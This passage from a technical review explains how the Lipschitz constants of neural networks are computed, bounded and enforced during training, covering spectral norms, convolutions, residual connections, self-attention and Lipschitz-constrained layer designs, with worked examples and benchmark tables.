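Only 0.23% of the matrix's entries can be non-zero, but the singular vectors are dense, so the SVD needs more memory than the matrix itself. A full SVD would also take at least 7 × 10¹⁵ multiplications, which makes it impractical on an ordinary computer. Later networks have much larger layers. The second layer of VGG-16 has 3.2 million inputs and as many neurons, so its matrix would take up 41 terabytes.

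The 290,400 ReLUs after AlexNet's first layer have 2^290,400 conceivable on-off patterns, a number with more than 87,000 digits. Leaving out impossible patterns may not help much, because the formula for the number of regions gives almost the same upper limit when a layer has more than half as many inputs as neurons, as this one does.

### The power method without the matrix

We can find the layer's spectral norm without writing down its matrix. The power method only needs the product MᵀMv for a given vector v, and Scaman and Virmaux obtain this product by automatic differentiation. For an affine layer f(x) = Mx + b, they define

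g(x) = ½ ‖f(x) − f(0)‖².

Subtracting f(0) removes the bias, so g(x) = ½‖Mx‖². The gradient of g at x is therefore MᵀMx (their Lemma 1), and libraries such as PyTorch can compute it for any affine layer they can run. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Start with a random vector v.
2. Replace v with the gradient of g at v, which is MᵀMv.
3. Divide v by its length.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a chosen number of times, then return ‖f(v) − f(0)‖, which equals ‖Mv‖.

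Each repetition runs the layer once forwards and once backwards, which takes about 210 million multiplications for AlexNet's first layer. Storing the filters, one input vector and one output vector takes about 2 MB, compared with 180 GB for the matrix. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues, 2023) timed a similar method on ResNet-152, an image classifier with about 150 layers. Running 100 repetitions for every convolution took three seconds in total.

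The number of repetitions needed depends on the gap between the first two singular values. Each repetition multiplies the part of v along each singular direction by the square of its singular value, so the ratio of the second part to the first is multiplied by (σ_2/σ_1)². For the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), this factor is 1/9. Starting from v = (1, 0), the estimate of the norm rises from 5 to 6.672 and then 6.7078, close to the true value of 6.7082. But if σ_2 is 99% of σ_1, halving the ratio takes about 34 repetitions. On random matrices with 2,000 rows and 1,000 columns, Delattre and colleagues needed from 90 to about 5,000 repetitions to reach the limit of numerical precision.

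Until v has converged to the direction that M stretches most, the estimate of the norm is too low. These errors compound with depth. If each of 50 norms is 1% too low, their product is 39% too low. The result is then no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound on the true Lipschitz constant, although it would probably still exceed it because the product bound is usually so loose.

### Why SeqLip needs more than the norm

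After the power method finds the largest singular value, we can remove that direction from the matrix and run the method again to find the next. Scaman and Virmaux point out that repeating this gives as many of the largest singular values as we want, but SeqLip needs every singular value and its singular vectors. AlexNet's first layer has up to 154,587 singular values, and the two vectors for each one take up 1.8 MB.

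This is why Scaman and Virmaux kept only 200 singular values per layer, which is 0.13% of the maximum for this layer. Even with a full decomposition, SeqLip would have to search through the 2^290,400 patterns.

### Spectral-norm bounds from above

Certification requires an upper bound on the norm. For convolutions, we can compute one quickly because the same weights recur at every position.

Suppose a filter takes the difference between neighbouring numbers in a row, x_j − x_{j+1}, with circular padding, meaning that the first number follows the last. A row of equal numbers becomes all zeros, and a row that alternates between 1 and −1 becomes one that alternates between 2 and −2. In general, a wave of any frequency keeps its frequency but may shift and change height. We can therefore treat each frequency separately, and the spectral norm is the largest factor by which any wave grows, which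 is 2 for this filter. A common shortcut arranges the filter's weights as a small matrix and takes that matrix's norm. For this filter, the shortcut gives the length of (1, −1), which is √2 and therefore too low.

Image layers have several channels, such as the three colours or the outputs of different filters. The Fourier transform, which splits a signal into waves, gives a small matrix for each frequency that describes how the layer mixes the channels. The layer's norm is the largest norm of any of these matrices. For example, a layer with 64 input and 64 output channels of 56 × 56 pixels has a full matrix with 40 billion entries. The Fourier transform replaces it with 3,136 matrices of size 64 × 64, which have 13 million entries in total.

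An SVD of every small matrix gives the exact norm for circular padding, but it is slow. Delattre and colleagues use a faster method called Gram iteration. It starts with a matrix G, replaces it with G\*G (where G\* is the transpose with complex conjugates), and repeats. Each step squares all the singular values. The Frobenius norm after each step, with the matching root, gives the bounds

(σ_1^p + σ_2^p + …)^(1/p) for p = 2, 4, 8, …

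The sum includes σ_1^p, so the bound is never below σ_1, and the largest term dominates as p grows. For the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), the first three bounds are 7.071, 6.729 and 6.7083. With c singular values, the bound is at most c^(1/p) times σ_1, so for 512 channels, the bound after seven squarings exceeds σ_1 by at most 2.5%.

Gram iteration has to store the matrix it squares, so it would not help with AlexNet's full matrix. It works well on the small Fourier matrices, as measurements by Delattre and colleagues show. The table gives each method's bound for a whole network, divided by the value from 100 repetitions of the power method.

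| Method | VGG-16: ratio | VGG-16: time | ResNet-152: ratio | ResNet-152: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power method, 100 repetitions | 1 | 0.64 s | 1 | 3.0 s |
| Fourier transform and SVD | 1.14 | 525 s | 1.92 | 725 s |
| Fourier transform and Gram iteration | 1.14 | 0.10 s | 1.92 | 0.26 s |
| Smallest norm of four rearranged filter matrices | 24 | 0.47 s | 84,000 | 2.1 s |
| Closed formula | 5 × 10⁹ | 0.03 s | 3 × 10⁹⁶ | 0.12 s |

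VGG-16 has 13 convolutions, so overestimating each one's norm by an average factor of 5.6 makes the closed formula five billion times too large. The method with four rearranged matrices should also give an upper bound, but it computes their norms with the power method, which can underestimate them. For one layer of ResNet-18, it returned 2.03, below the reference value of 2.05.

The ratios of 1.14 and 1.92 probably reflect a difference in padding, since these networks surround the image with zeros, while the Fourier calculation wraps it around. The Fourier norm can be smaller than the norm with zero padding, so it is not always an upper bound. For the difference filter on a row of three numbers, the Fourier norm is 1.73 and the norm with zero padding is 1.80. Doing the Fourier calculation for a slightly larger image gives a valid bound, because the extra border keeps opposite edges apart.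 In this example, using a row of four numbers gives a bound of 2.

Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen (2024, *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings*) also bound the zero-padded norm directly. Apart from effects at the border, multiplying a convolution by its own transpose gives another convolution, whose filter is the original filter combined with itself, so they can square the filter instead of the huge matrix. Repeated squaring widens a 3-pixel filter to 5, 9 and then 17 pixels, regardless of image size.

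These guarantees cover filters that move one pixel at a time. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) extends such bounds to larger steps, since skipping positions only deletes rows and columns from the matrix, which cannot increase its norm, but the bound may become looser. According to *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), circular approximations can have large errors for other kinds of convolution.

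*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) describes the exact Fourier norm and a short, five-step run of the power method as the two most widely used estimates for convolutions. It states that rescaling the weights with either estimate keeps the layer's norm at or below 1. This is true of the Fourier norm, but the power method can underestimate the norm, and dividing by an estimate that is 1% too low leaves a norm of about 1.01.

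### How the costs grow

Spectral norms are therefore practical to compute even for large layers, but the other methods require heavy computation at much smaller sizes. The table compares the methods for a fully connected network with d inputs, K affine layers and n neurons in each hidden layer. The example has ten affine layers, 1,000 neurons per hidden layer and 3,072 inputs, enough for a small colour photograph from CIFAR-10.

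| Method | Growth in time | Growth in memory | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product bound, per repetition of the power method | dn + Kn² | dn + n² | 22 million multiplications |
| Exact SeqLip | K · 2ⁿ spectral norms | dn + n² | 10³⁰² patterns |
| LipSDP, as one program | about (d + Kn)³ | (d + Kn)² | one matrix with 12,072 rows |
| Layer-by-layer SDP bounds, closed form | dn² + Kn³ | dn + n² | matrices with 1,000 rows |
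| Exact search, worst case | n^((K−1)d) regions, or 2^((K−1)n) patterns if that is fewer | one record per unfinished region | up to 2^9,000 patterns |

Extra depth adds relatively little computation for the product bound, SeqLip and the layer-by-layer bounds, because they handle one layer or one pair of layers at a time. For LipSDP, doubling the depth increases the computation by nearly as much as doubling the width, because both double the number of neurons. LipSDP took 735 seconds for 3,000 neurons in the experiments described earlier. If the time kept growing with the cube of the matrix size, LipSDP would take about 13 hours on the example. The closed-form layer-by-layer bounds need roughly 10¹⁰ multiplications, which take seconds. Versions that solve a small semidefinite program for each layer take longer.

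For convolutions, width is the main obstacle because n counts neurons, not filters. For AlexNet's first layer alone, LipSDP needs a matrix with 444,987 rows, which takes almost 800 GB. Even a layer-by-layer method needs one with 290,400 rows, or 337 GB. The Fourier shortcut does not help because it relies on every position having the same weights, and giving each neuron its own multiplier, or its own slope in an activation pattern, breaks that repetition. LipDiff, the gradient-based method from the previous section, avoids storing the large matrix.

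### Residual connections

Most large networks today have residual connections in addition to a simple chain of layers. A residual connection adds the input x of a block of layers to the block's output φ(x), giving x + φ(x). By the triangle inequality, the Lipschitz constant of this sum is at most 1 + L_φ, where L_φ is the Lipschitz constant of φ.

Luo and colleagues prove a more general bound for any network without loops. They multiply the constants along each path from the input to the output, then add the products. Two residual blocks in a row have four paths, which give 1 + L_1 + L_2 + L_1L_2. The number of paths doubles with each block, but this sum equals (1 + L_1)(1 + L_2), so for a chain of blocks we can multiply one factor per block instead of listing the paths. The two forms give the same value for such a chain, although Luo and colleagues describe the factored form as significantly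 tighter.

Adding 1 for every connection makes the bound grow quickly. If each φ has a constant of 1, the bound for 50 blocks is 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. The sum also doesn't account for cancellation between the two branches. If φ(x) = −x/2, the block computes x/2 and has a constant of 0.5, but the bound is 1.5.

### Self-attention has no finite global constant

Transformers process a sequence of vectors, one for each token (a word or part of a word). Self-attention applies a linear map to these vectors, and each output is a weighted average of the results. It also takes dot products between the vectors after applying other linear maps, and the softmax function turns these products into positive weights that add up to 1.

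Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, prove that this operation has no finite global Lipschitz constant. The idea is already visible when each of the N tokens is a single number. The weight of token j in output i is then proportional to exp(a·x_i·x_j), where a is a fixed number that depends on the layer's weights. If x_i = 0, all tokens get the same weight, and the derivative of output i with respect to x_i is

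1/N + a · (the variance of the N tokens).

The variance has no upper limit. With a = 1, the derivative is 67 for the tokens 0, 10 and −10, and 6,667 for 0, 100 and −100. Raising the first token slightly above zero shifts weight from the large negative token to the large positive one, and the farther apart these two are, the more the average moves. Kim and colleagues show that adding biases does not fix the problem.

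One remedy is to bound the inputs. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) notes that all existing upper bounds for standard self-attention need this restriction, but does not consider it a serious limitation, because a transformer in practice has only finitely many possible inputs. The resulting bounds can still be very large. Luo and colleagues cite one by Castin and colleagues (2024) for n tokens whose vectors have length at most R:

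√3 · ‖W_V‖ · √(‖A‖²R⁴(4n + 1) + n).

The matrix W_V acts on the vectors before averaging, and A combines the matrices used in the dot products. If both have a spectral norm of 1, the bound for 1,000 token vectors of length at most 10 is about 11,000. Multiplying the bounds for twelve such layers would give about 10⁴⁸, even if every vector stayed within length 10.

The other remedy is to change the attention mechanism. Kim and colleagues replace the dot product with the negative squared distance between two vectors and compute both vectors with the same linear map. This version has a finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, but their Euclidean bound still grows with the number of tokens N, roughly as √N · log N. For one attention layer with 1,000 tokens and 64-dimensional heads, the bound is about 74 times a product of weight norms.

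### What recent work achieves for transformers

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, trained transformers with up to 145 million parameters while limiting the norms of their weight matrices. They also changed the architecture:

- Attention divides the dot products by the vector dimension instead of its square root. With an additional factor of 1/3, its constant is at most 1 as long as the input vectors stay within a fixed size.
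- With N blocks, each residual connection computes (N−1)/N · x + 1/N · φ(x) instead of x + φ(x). If every φ has a constant of 1, the whole chain does too.
- The network has no layer normalisation, which rescales vectors to a standard size and can magnify small differences enormously when the spread of a vector's entries is close to zero.

They measure the size of a sequence by the largest root-mean-square value among its token vectors, so their bounds are not directly comparable with Euclidean ones. The accuracy in the table is the share of next tokens in internet text that the model predicted correctly.

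| Upper bound on the Lipschitz constant | Accuracy | Largest activation found |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |
| None (standard model) | 39.4% | 148,480 |

Matching the standard model required a bound of 10²⁶⁴ and four times as much training text. The new residual connection keeps the bound from growing with depth only if each block's Lipschitz constant stays near 1. With 12 blocks, constants of 100 would give a bound of about 4 × 10¹¹.

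The small activations suggest that the bound of 10²⁶⁴ is far too pessimistic, although they come from a sample of text rather than a search for the worst case. Newhouse and colleagues combined simple bounds for each component and left tighter methods such as LipSDP to future work. In smaller experiments, with models of about two million parameters, their transformer trained on Shakespeare reached 60% accuracy with a bound below 2.

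*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) shows that a transformer can be expressive even with a small Lipschitz constant. It proposes a transformer in which, if one chosen token changes and the rest of the sequence stays fixed, the output changes by no more than the token did, however long the sequence is. On a bounded region, such transformers can approximate any function with the same property arbitrarily closely. This theoretical result does not establish how large the network would have to be or how well it would train.

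For models with billions of parameters, researchers may settle for estimating the Lipschitz constant from samples. *Fitting Is Not Enough* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied how storing the weights of LLaMA-2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model, at lower precision affects its sensitivity to input changes. The researchers computed the gradient of the model's prediction error with respect to its input vectors on sample texts. The largest gradient is a lower bound on the constant, and they used the average to track changes. Nearly all tokens had gradients below 0.02, but a few had much larger ones. The Lipschitz constant depends on these rare extremes, though the average can show whether a model has become more sensitive overall.

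## Why is a tight bound too costly to recompute during training?

A neural network learns through a long series of small updates. In each update, the training software measures the network's error on a small batch of examples, computes the gradient of that error with respect to every weight, and moves the weights a short step in the direction that reduces the error. To also keep the Lipschitz constant low, the software must compute a bound for the new weights after every update, along with the gradient of that bound, which shows how to change the weights to lower it.

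### The budget for a training run

ECLipsE took 4 minutes 46 seconds to bound the Lipschitz constant of a network that Kuang and colleagues trained in only about five minutes. A longer training run might have 100,000 updates, and computing this bound after each one would take 331 days. Even the rescaled product bound, which takes 31 seconds to compute, would add 36 days.

The table makes the same calculation for the small digit classifiers of Jordan and Dimakis, which had 60 hidden neurons.

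| Method | One bound | 100,000 bounds |
|---|---|---|
| LipMIP (exact) | 69 s | 80 days |
| LipSDP (slowest variant) | 21 s | 24 days |
| LipLP | 0.23 s | 6 hours |
| Greedy SeqLip | 0.022 s | 37 minutes |
| FastLip | 0.002 s | 3 minutes |
| Product bound | under 0.001 s | under 2 minutes |

The times for LipMIP, LipLP and FastLip are for a small ball around one image. Bounding the local constant around each of 60 images in a batch would take 60 times as long, or more than three hours for FastLip.

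Computing the bound less often would reduce the added time. One ECLipsE bound per pass through the data would add 16 hours to a run of 200 passes. But if each pass has 1,000 updates, nearly all of them would lack a current value or gradient of the bound.

### The gradient of a spectral norm

The product bound and its gradient both take very little computation. For one layer with weight matrix M, let v_1 be the unit vector that M stretches most and u_1 the unit vector in the direction of Mv_1. The spectral norm is then u_1·(Mv_1). A small change in M also changes u_1 and v_1, but those changes have no first-order effect on the norm because the two vectors already maximise the expression. The derivative with respect to M_ij is therefore entry i of u_1 times entry j of v_1, so the gradient is u_1v_1ᵀ.

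For the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), u_1 = (1, 3)/√10 and v_1 = (1, 1)/√2. The derivative of the norm with respect to the entry 4 is 3/√20 ≈ 0.67, so raising that entry by 0.1 should raise the norm by about 0.067. The norm rises from 6.708 to 6.776.

To get the gradient of the whole network's product bound with respect to one layer's weights, we multiply that layer's u_1v_1ᵀ by the norms of the other layers. The formula fails only if the layer's two largest singular values are equal, because the norm is not differentiable there.

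The power method finds u_1 and v_1 together with the norm, and during training it can start from the previous update's v_1. In the example, the old v_1 already gives the new norm to within 0.005%. One or two repetitions per layer are therefore usually enough. Spectral normalisation uses this shortcut to limit a layer's norm by dividing the weight matrix by the current estimate after each update.

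For a fully connected layer and a batch of 60 examples, an ordinary update takes about 180 multiplications of a vector by the matrix or its transpose. One iteration of the power method adds only two, or about 1% more computation. A certificate for the finished network still requires upper bounds on the norms.

### SeqLip and semidefinite programs when the weights move

SeqLip benefits much less from earlier results. An update changes every weight matrix, and so every singular value decomposition, and can also change which activation pattern is worst. Suppose M_1 = (1, 1)ᵀ and M_2 = (1.01, −1). With free slopes, the Jacobian is 1.01·σ_1 − σ_2, which is largest in absolute value when only the first neuron is on. The gradient of the bound therefore affects only the first neuron's weights. If an update lowers 1.01 to 0.99, both neurons switch, and the worst pattern has only the second neuron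 on.

A greedy search started from the old pattern would miss this. With only the first neuron on, the Jacobian is 0.99, and raising σ_2 slightly makes it smaller, so the search stops there, and would do so even if the second output weight had grown to −100. Training against this estimate would therefore not limit that weight.

An exact search avoids the problem, but with 20 neurons per layer, 100,000 updates would require about 10¹¹ spectral norms for each hidden layer.

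LipSDP, a semidefinite program, poses a different difficulty because its condition is convex only while the weights are fixed. During training the weights vary along with the multipliers, and the condition contains products of the two, which can make the permitted set nonconvex. For example, λ·w ≤ 4 allows λ = 1 with w = 4, and λ = 4 with w = 1, but not their average, λ = w = 2.5, whose product is 6.25. Without convexity, a solver is no longer guaranteed to find the best solution.

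ul Abdeen and colleagues describe an earlier remedy, which fixes the multipliers in advance. This makes the condition convex in the weights, but choosing the multipliers takes a separate LipSDP calculation, and keeping them fixed loosens the bound. Their own method, Lip-Loop, changes variables so that the condition is convex in the new weights and multipliers together. It alternates between ordinary training and a semidefinite program, with a penalty that keeps the two sets of weights consistent.

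On handwritten digits, Lip-Loop produced a network with a Lipschitz bound of 9.8 and 97.1% accuracy, while ordinary training produced one with a bound of 140.6 and 96.5% accuracy. The semidefinite step is still slow for large networks, and the method may not converge to the best network.

Larger networks need a lot of memory even without a standard solver. In the same study, training a six-layer CIFAR-10 network with LipDiff, the gradient-based version of LipSDP, took 46 minutes and used 60 GB. Using exact eigenvalues instead of the Lanczos approximation increased the time to ten hours. For an 18-layer ImageNet network, LipDiff needed 117 GB, and the version with exact eigenvalues could not run.

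ul Abdeen and colleagues also propose a faster method that needed only 0.24 GB for the CIFAR-10 network. It gave a bound of 13.6, compared with 14.8 for LipDiff. This method treats each layer separately, so it certifies only the product bound, and because it checks random projections of the weight matrices, it does so only with high probability. The two methods trained different networks, so the comparison does not show which bound is tighter. It does suggest that training can make even a product bound small.

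### How the bounds change as a network learns

If the error of a quickly computed bound stayed constant during training, we could measure it once and correct for it. Jordan and Dimakis tested how the error changes on a network with two inputs and 80 hidden neurons, trained to separate two classes of points in a square. They saved the network every 25 passes through the data, up to 1,000 passes, and used LipMIP to compute its exact ℓ∞ constant over the square each time.

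The exact constant rose during training, and the estimates drifted further from it. A correction measured early in training would therefore be unreliable later.

Jordan and Dimakis also compared training methods that might lower the constant. Weight decay, which adds a multiple of the squared weights to the error, gave a higher exact constant than no regularisation. Adversarial training, which replaces each training point with one altered to increase the error, lowered the constant the most. They used a single synthetic dataset and chose penalties too weak to reduce training accuracy, so weight decay may behave differently with other data or stronger penalties.

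In ul Abdeen and colleagues' digit experiments, for example, weight decay lowered the certified bound from 140.6 to 15.3, but accuracy fell to 90.4%. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because a bound can fall while the true constant rises. According to Luo and colleagues, how the constant evolves during training is an open problem.

### What it costs to enforce a loose bound

If training keeps the product bound below a limit, the true constant stays below it too. But the limit also rules out networks whose true constant is low enough and whose product bound is not. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, illustrate this with the absolute value function:

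|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The network's Lipschitz constant is 1. The two weight matrices, (1, −1)ᵀ and (1, 1), each have spectral norm √2, so the product bound is 2.

For the ℓ∞ norm, no ReLU network of any depth can represent |x| with a product bound below 2. The proof uses a quantity I, which adds the sizes of all the changes in a function's slope to the absolute values of its slopes at the far left and far right. For a straight line of slope 1, I is 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. For |x|, the slope changes from −1 to 1, so I is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. A ReLU never increases I, and an affine layer multiplies it by at most the layer's norm. A network with product bound k therefore has I ≤ 2k, so representing |x| requires k ≥ 2.

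The gap between the product bound and the true constant is larger for more complicated functions. A zigzag with slopes of 1 and −1 and ten turns has I = 22, so its product bound must be at least 11, although its true constant is 1. No ReLU network with a finite product bound can approximate sin(x) arbitrarily well over all inputs.

Huster and colleagues state that the result also limits networks in the Euclidean norm, but this does not follow. With one hidden layer, 2 is indeed the minimum for |x|. A second hidden layer allows a lower value, for example with the weights

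M_1 = (1, −1)ᵀ/√2, M_2 with columns (2, 2, −1)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3, M_3 = (2, 1, 1)/√2.

This network also computes |x|, but its spectral norms are 1, 1 and √3, so its product bound is about 1.73.

A Euclidean product bound of exactly 1 is impossible at any depth. A network with that bound could have a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere only if no ReLU shrank the change passing through it. Every neuron whose input changes would then have to stay active, which would make the network's output a straight line.

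Ordinary training doesn't find the representation with the smallest product bound either. Splittgerber trained 20 small ReLU networks on samples of |x| without any Lipschitz constraint and computed their true Lipschitz constants with ExLipBaB. The true constants averaged 1.15, while the product bounds averaged 3.12. For networks with GroupSort activations, the averages were 1.01 and 1.62, and the average test error was the same as for the ReLU networks.

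Huster and colleagues argue that this lack of expressive power, not the goal of a small constant, limits certification. For 95% of handwritten digit images, the nearest image of a different digit is at least 4.06 away in Euclidean distance. They show that a function with a small Lipschitz constant could separate such images with a certified radius of about 2. A small constant therefore does not rule out a large radius, although this function would probably do badly on new images because it has a cone-shaped peak or dip around each training image.

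In networks with 500 hidden neurons, penalising the product bound during training at first increased the certified radii, but stronger penalties reduced accuracy without increasing the radii further. Results were similar on training and test images, which suggests that the penalty kept the networks from fitting the data well enough.

Training with a tighter bound allows the network to represent more functions. For the two-neuron version of |x|, the Jacobian with free slopes is σ_1 − σ_2, so the formal constant is 1. Huster and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer against a semidefinite bound on the formal ℓ∞ constant and obtained better certificates than with the product bound. Along one line through the input space, the slope of the learned function varied more than the product bound would have allowed.

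### Layers that satisfy the limit by design

Instead of computing a bound after every update, we can construct the layers so that no update can break the limit. A rotation is the simplest example. The Cayley transform turns any matrix B with Bᵀ = −B into an orthogonal matrix, which preserves the length of every vector:

(I + B/2)(I − B/2)⁻¹.

In two dimensions, B has one free number, b, and the result is a rotation by 2·arctan(b/2). Training can change b freely, and the layer's norm stays exactly 1.

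Björck orthogonalisation instead adjusts an ordinary weight matrix after each update to bring its singular values close to 1. Its simplest version repeatedly replaces W with 1.5·W − 0.5·WWᵀW, which changes each singular value s to 1.5s − 0.5s³. A singular value of 0.8 becomes 0.944, then 0.995, then 0.99997. If all the singular values start at or below 1, stopping early leaves some of them too small, but none can exceed 1.

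Orthogonal layers work well with GroupSort, because sorting also preserves length. A network that sorts in groups of two can compute |x| with a product bound of 1. The first layer produces x/√2 and −x/√2, and sorting puts the larger first. The output layer then subtracts the second from the first and divides by √2.

Orthogonal matrices restrict each layer to rotating or reflecting its input, or dropping some directions if it has fewer outputs than inputs. Keeping the matrices orthogonal also takes time. Kuang and colleagues left these networks out of their classification tests because they took too long to run.

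Other designs use the fact that the slopes of ReLU lie between 0 and 1. A Convex Potential Layer (CPL) computes

h − (2/‖W‖²) · W ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

The layer's Jacobian is I − (2/‖W‖²) · W D Wᵀ, where D contains the neurons' slopes. The eigenvalues of W D Wᵀ lie between 0 and ‖W‖², so the Jacobian's eigenvalues lie between −1 and 1, and the layer's Lipschitz constant is at most 1. With a single neuron, W = 1 and b = 0, the layer computes h − 2·ReLU(h) = −|h|. A ReLU network without this shortcut cannot compute −|h| with a product bound of 1.

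SDP-based Lipschitz Layers (SLL) replace ‖W‖² with a separate number for each neuron, computed from sums of the absolute values of entries in WᵀW, so the layer doesn't need a spectral norm.

Sandwich layers build the LipSDP condition into the weights. Each layer has the form

√2 · Aᵀ Ψ ReLU(√2 · Ψ⁻¹ B h + b),

where Ψ is a diagonal matrix that rescales the neurons, and A and B satisfy AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I. A Cayley transform produces A and B from unrestricted numbers, so ordinary training can adjust them without a semidefinite solver.

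These designs cannot be used to certify an existing network, because the limit is part of the architecture. They can also leave much of the permitted constant unused. In networks certified to have a constant of at most 1, Kuang and colleagues searched for the pair of inputs whose distance the network stretched the most. The largest stretch factors they found were 0.11 to 0.39 for Sandwich, 0.11 to 0.51 for SLL, and 0.65 to 0.99 for networks that sorted whole layers. The search may have missed pairs that are stretched more, so the true constants could be higher.

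### Training directly against the product bound

Kuang and colleagues instead keep the product bound and change the network to make the bound tighter. They first consider a network without activation functions that computes the identity. If M_1 = diag(10, 1) and M_2 = diag(0.1, 1), the product bound is 10, although the true constant is 1. Training can move the factor of 10 out of the first layer, which lowers the bound without changing the function. They prove that, at any depth, the bound reaches 1 exactly when every matrix stretches all directions equally.

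This result does not cover networks with activation functions, but Tsuzuku and colleagues had seen a similar effect in practice. Their bound became much tighter when they trained with it.

To remove other causes of looseness, Kuang and colleagues replace ReLU with a pair of functions, so each neuron turns its input x into two outputs, cos x and sin x. The squares of their slopes, −sin x and cos x, always add up to 1, so the activation layer preserves the length of every small change and no neuron can go dead.

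The pair also makes biases unnecessary, since

sin(x + b) = sin b · cos x + cos b · sin x.

The function sin(x) + sin(x + π) is zero everywhere, but an ordinary network that computes it with two sine neurons has a product bound of 2. In the new form, the weights on cos x and sin x are both 0, so the bound is also 0. The new network can also represent sin(x) with a bound of 1.

A trainable scale s for each neuron changes the outputs to s·cos(x/s) and s·sin(x/s). The combined length of the slopes stays the same, so the bound does not change. Because cosine and sine are bounded, these networks can match an unbounded function such as |x| only on a limited region.

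Training minimises the error plus μ times the product bound. Every 200 updates, the method multiplies μ by the ratio of the current bound to the target. If the bound is twice the target, μ doubles. The bound therefore hovers around the target and may end slightly above it. In one of the ten classification runs with the new activation, it ended at 77.6, above the target of 77.4.

Kuang and colleagues compared this method with several others on handwritten digits. The networks had hidden layers of width 100, and each trained for 200,000 updates. The table gives the training loss at three of the ten limits. Almost-Orthogonal Layers (AOL) keep each layer's norm at most 1 by rescaling the columns of its weight matrix.

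| Limit | Sandwich | CPL | SLL | AOL | ReLU with product bound | Cosine–sine with product bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.7 × 10⁻² | 3.3 × 10⁻³ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 27.8 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 100 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 8.4 × 10⁻⁹ |

The cosine–sine networks had the lowest loss at seven of the ten limits, and CPL had the lowest at the three strictest. The new activation matters most when the limit is strict. At a limit of 10, ReLU networks trained in the same way had six times the loss of the cosine–sine networks, but at 100 even the ReLU networks did better than Sandwich.

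The practical advantage is smaller than these ratios because this loss is roughly e^(−margin) for a confidently classified image. The 2.5-fold difference in loss between Sandwich and the cosine–sine network at a limit of 100 corresponds to margins of about 18.6 and 17.7, so the certified radius would be only about 5% larger. Test accuracy was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method and limit.

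The second experiment gave a clearer result. It used autoencoders, which compress an image to a few numbers and then reconstruct it, with the Lipschitz constant limited to 1. The cosine–sine networks had the lowest reconstruction error at all five compressed sizes tested, from 8 to 128 numbers. Their error was 12% to 24% below that of principal component analysis, the best linear method. No other network beat the linear method by more than about 0.5%, and several did worse.

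The limit of 1 in this experiment applies to the distance each network learned, not to Euclidean distance. Nothing restricted how unevenly the learned distance weighted different directions, so the Euclidean constant could be much larger. The autoencoder results come from a single random seed. Both experiments used only small networks and handwritten digits, so they don't show whether the method would keep its advantage on larger networks or full-size photographs.
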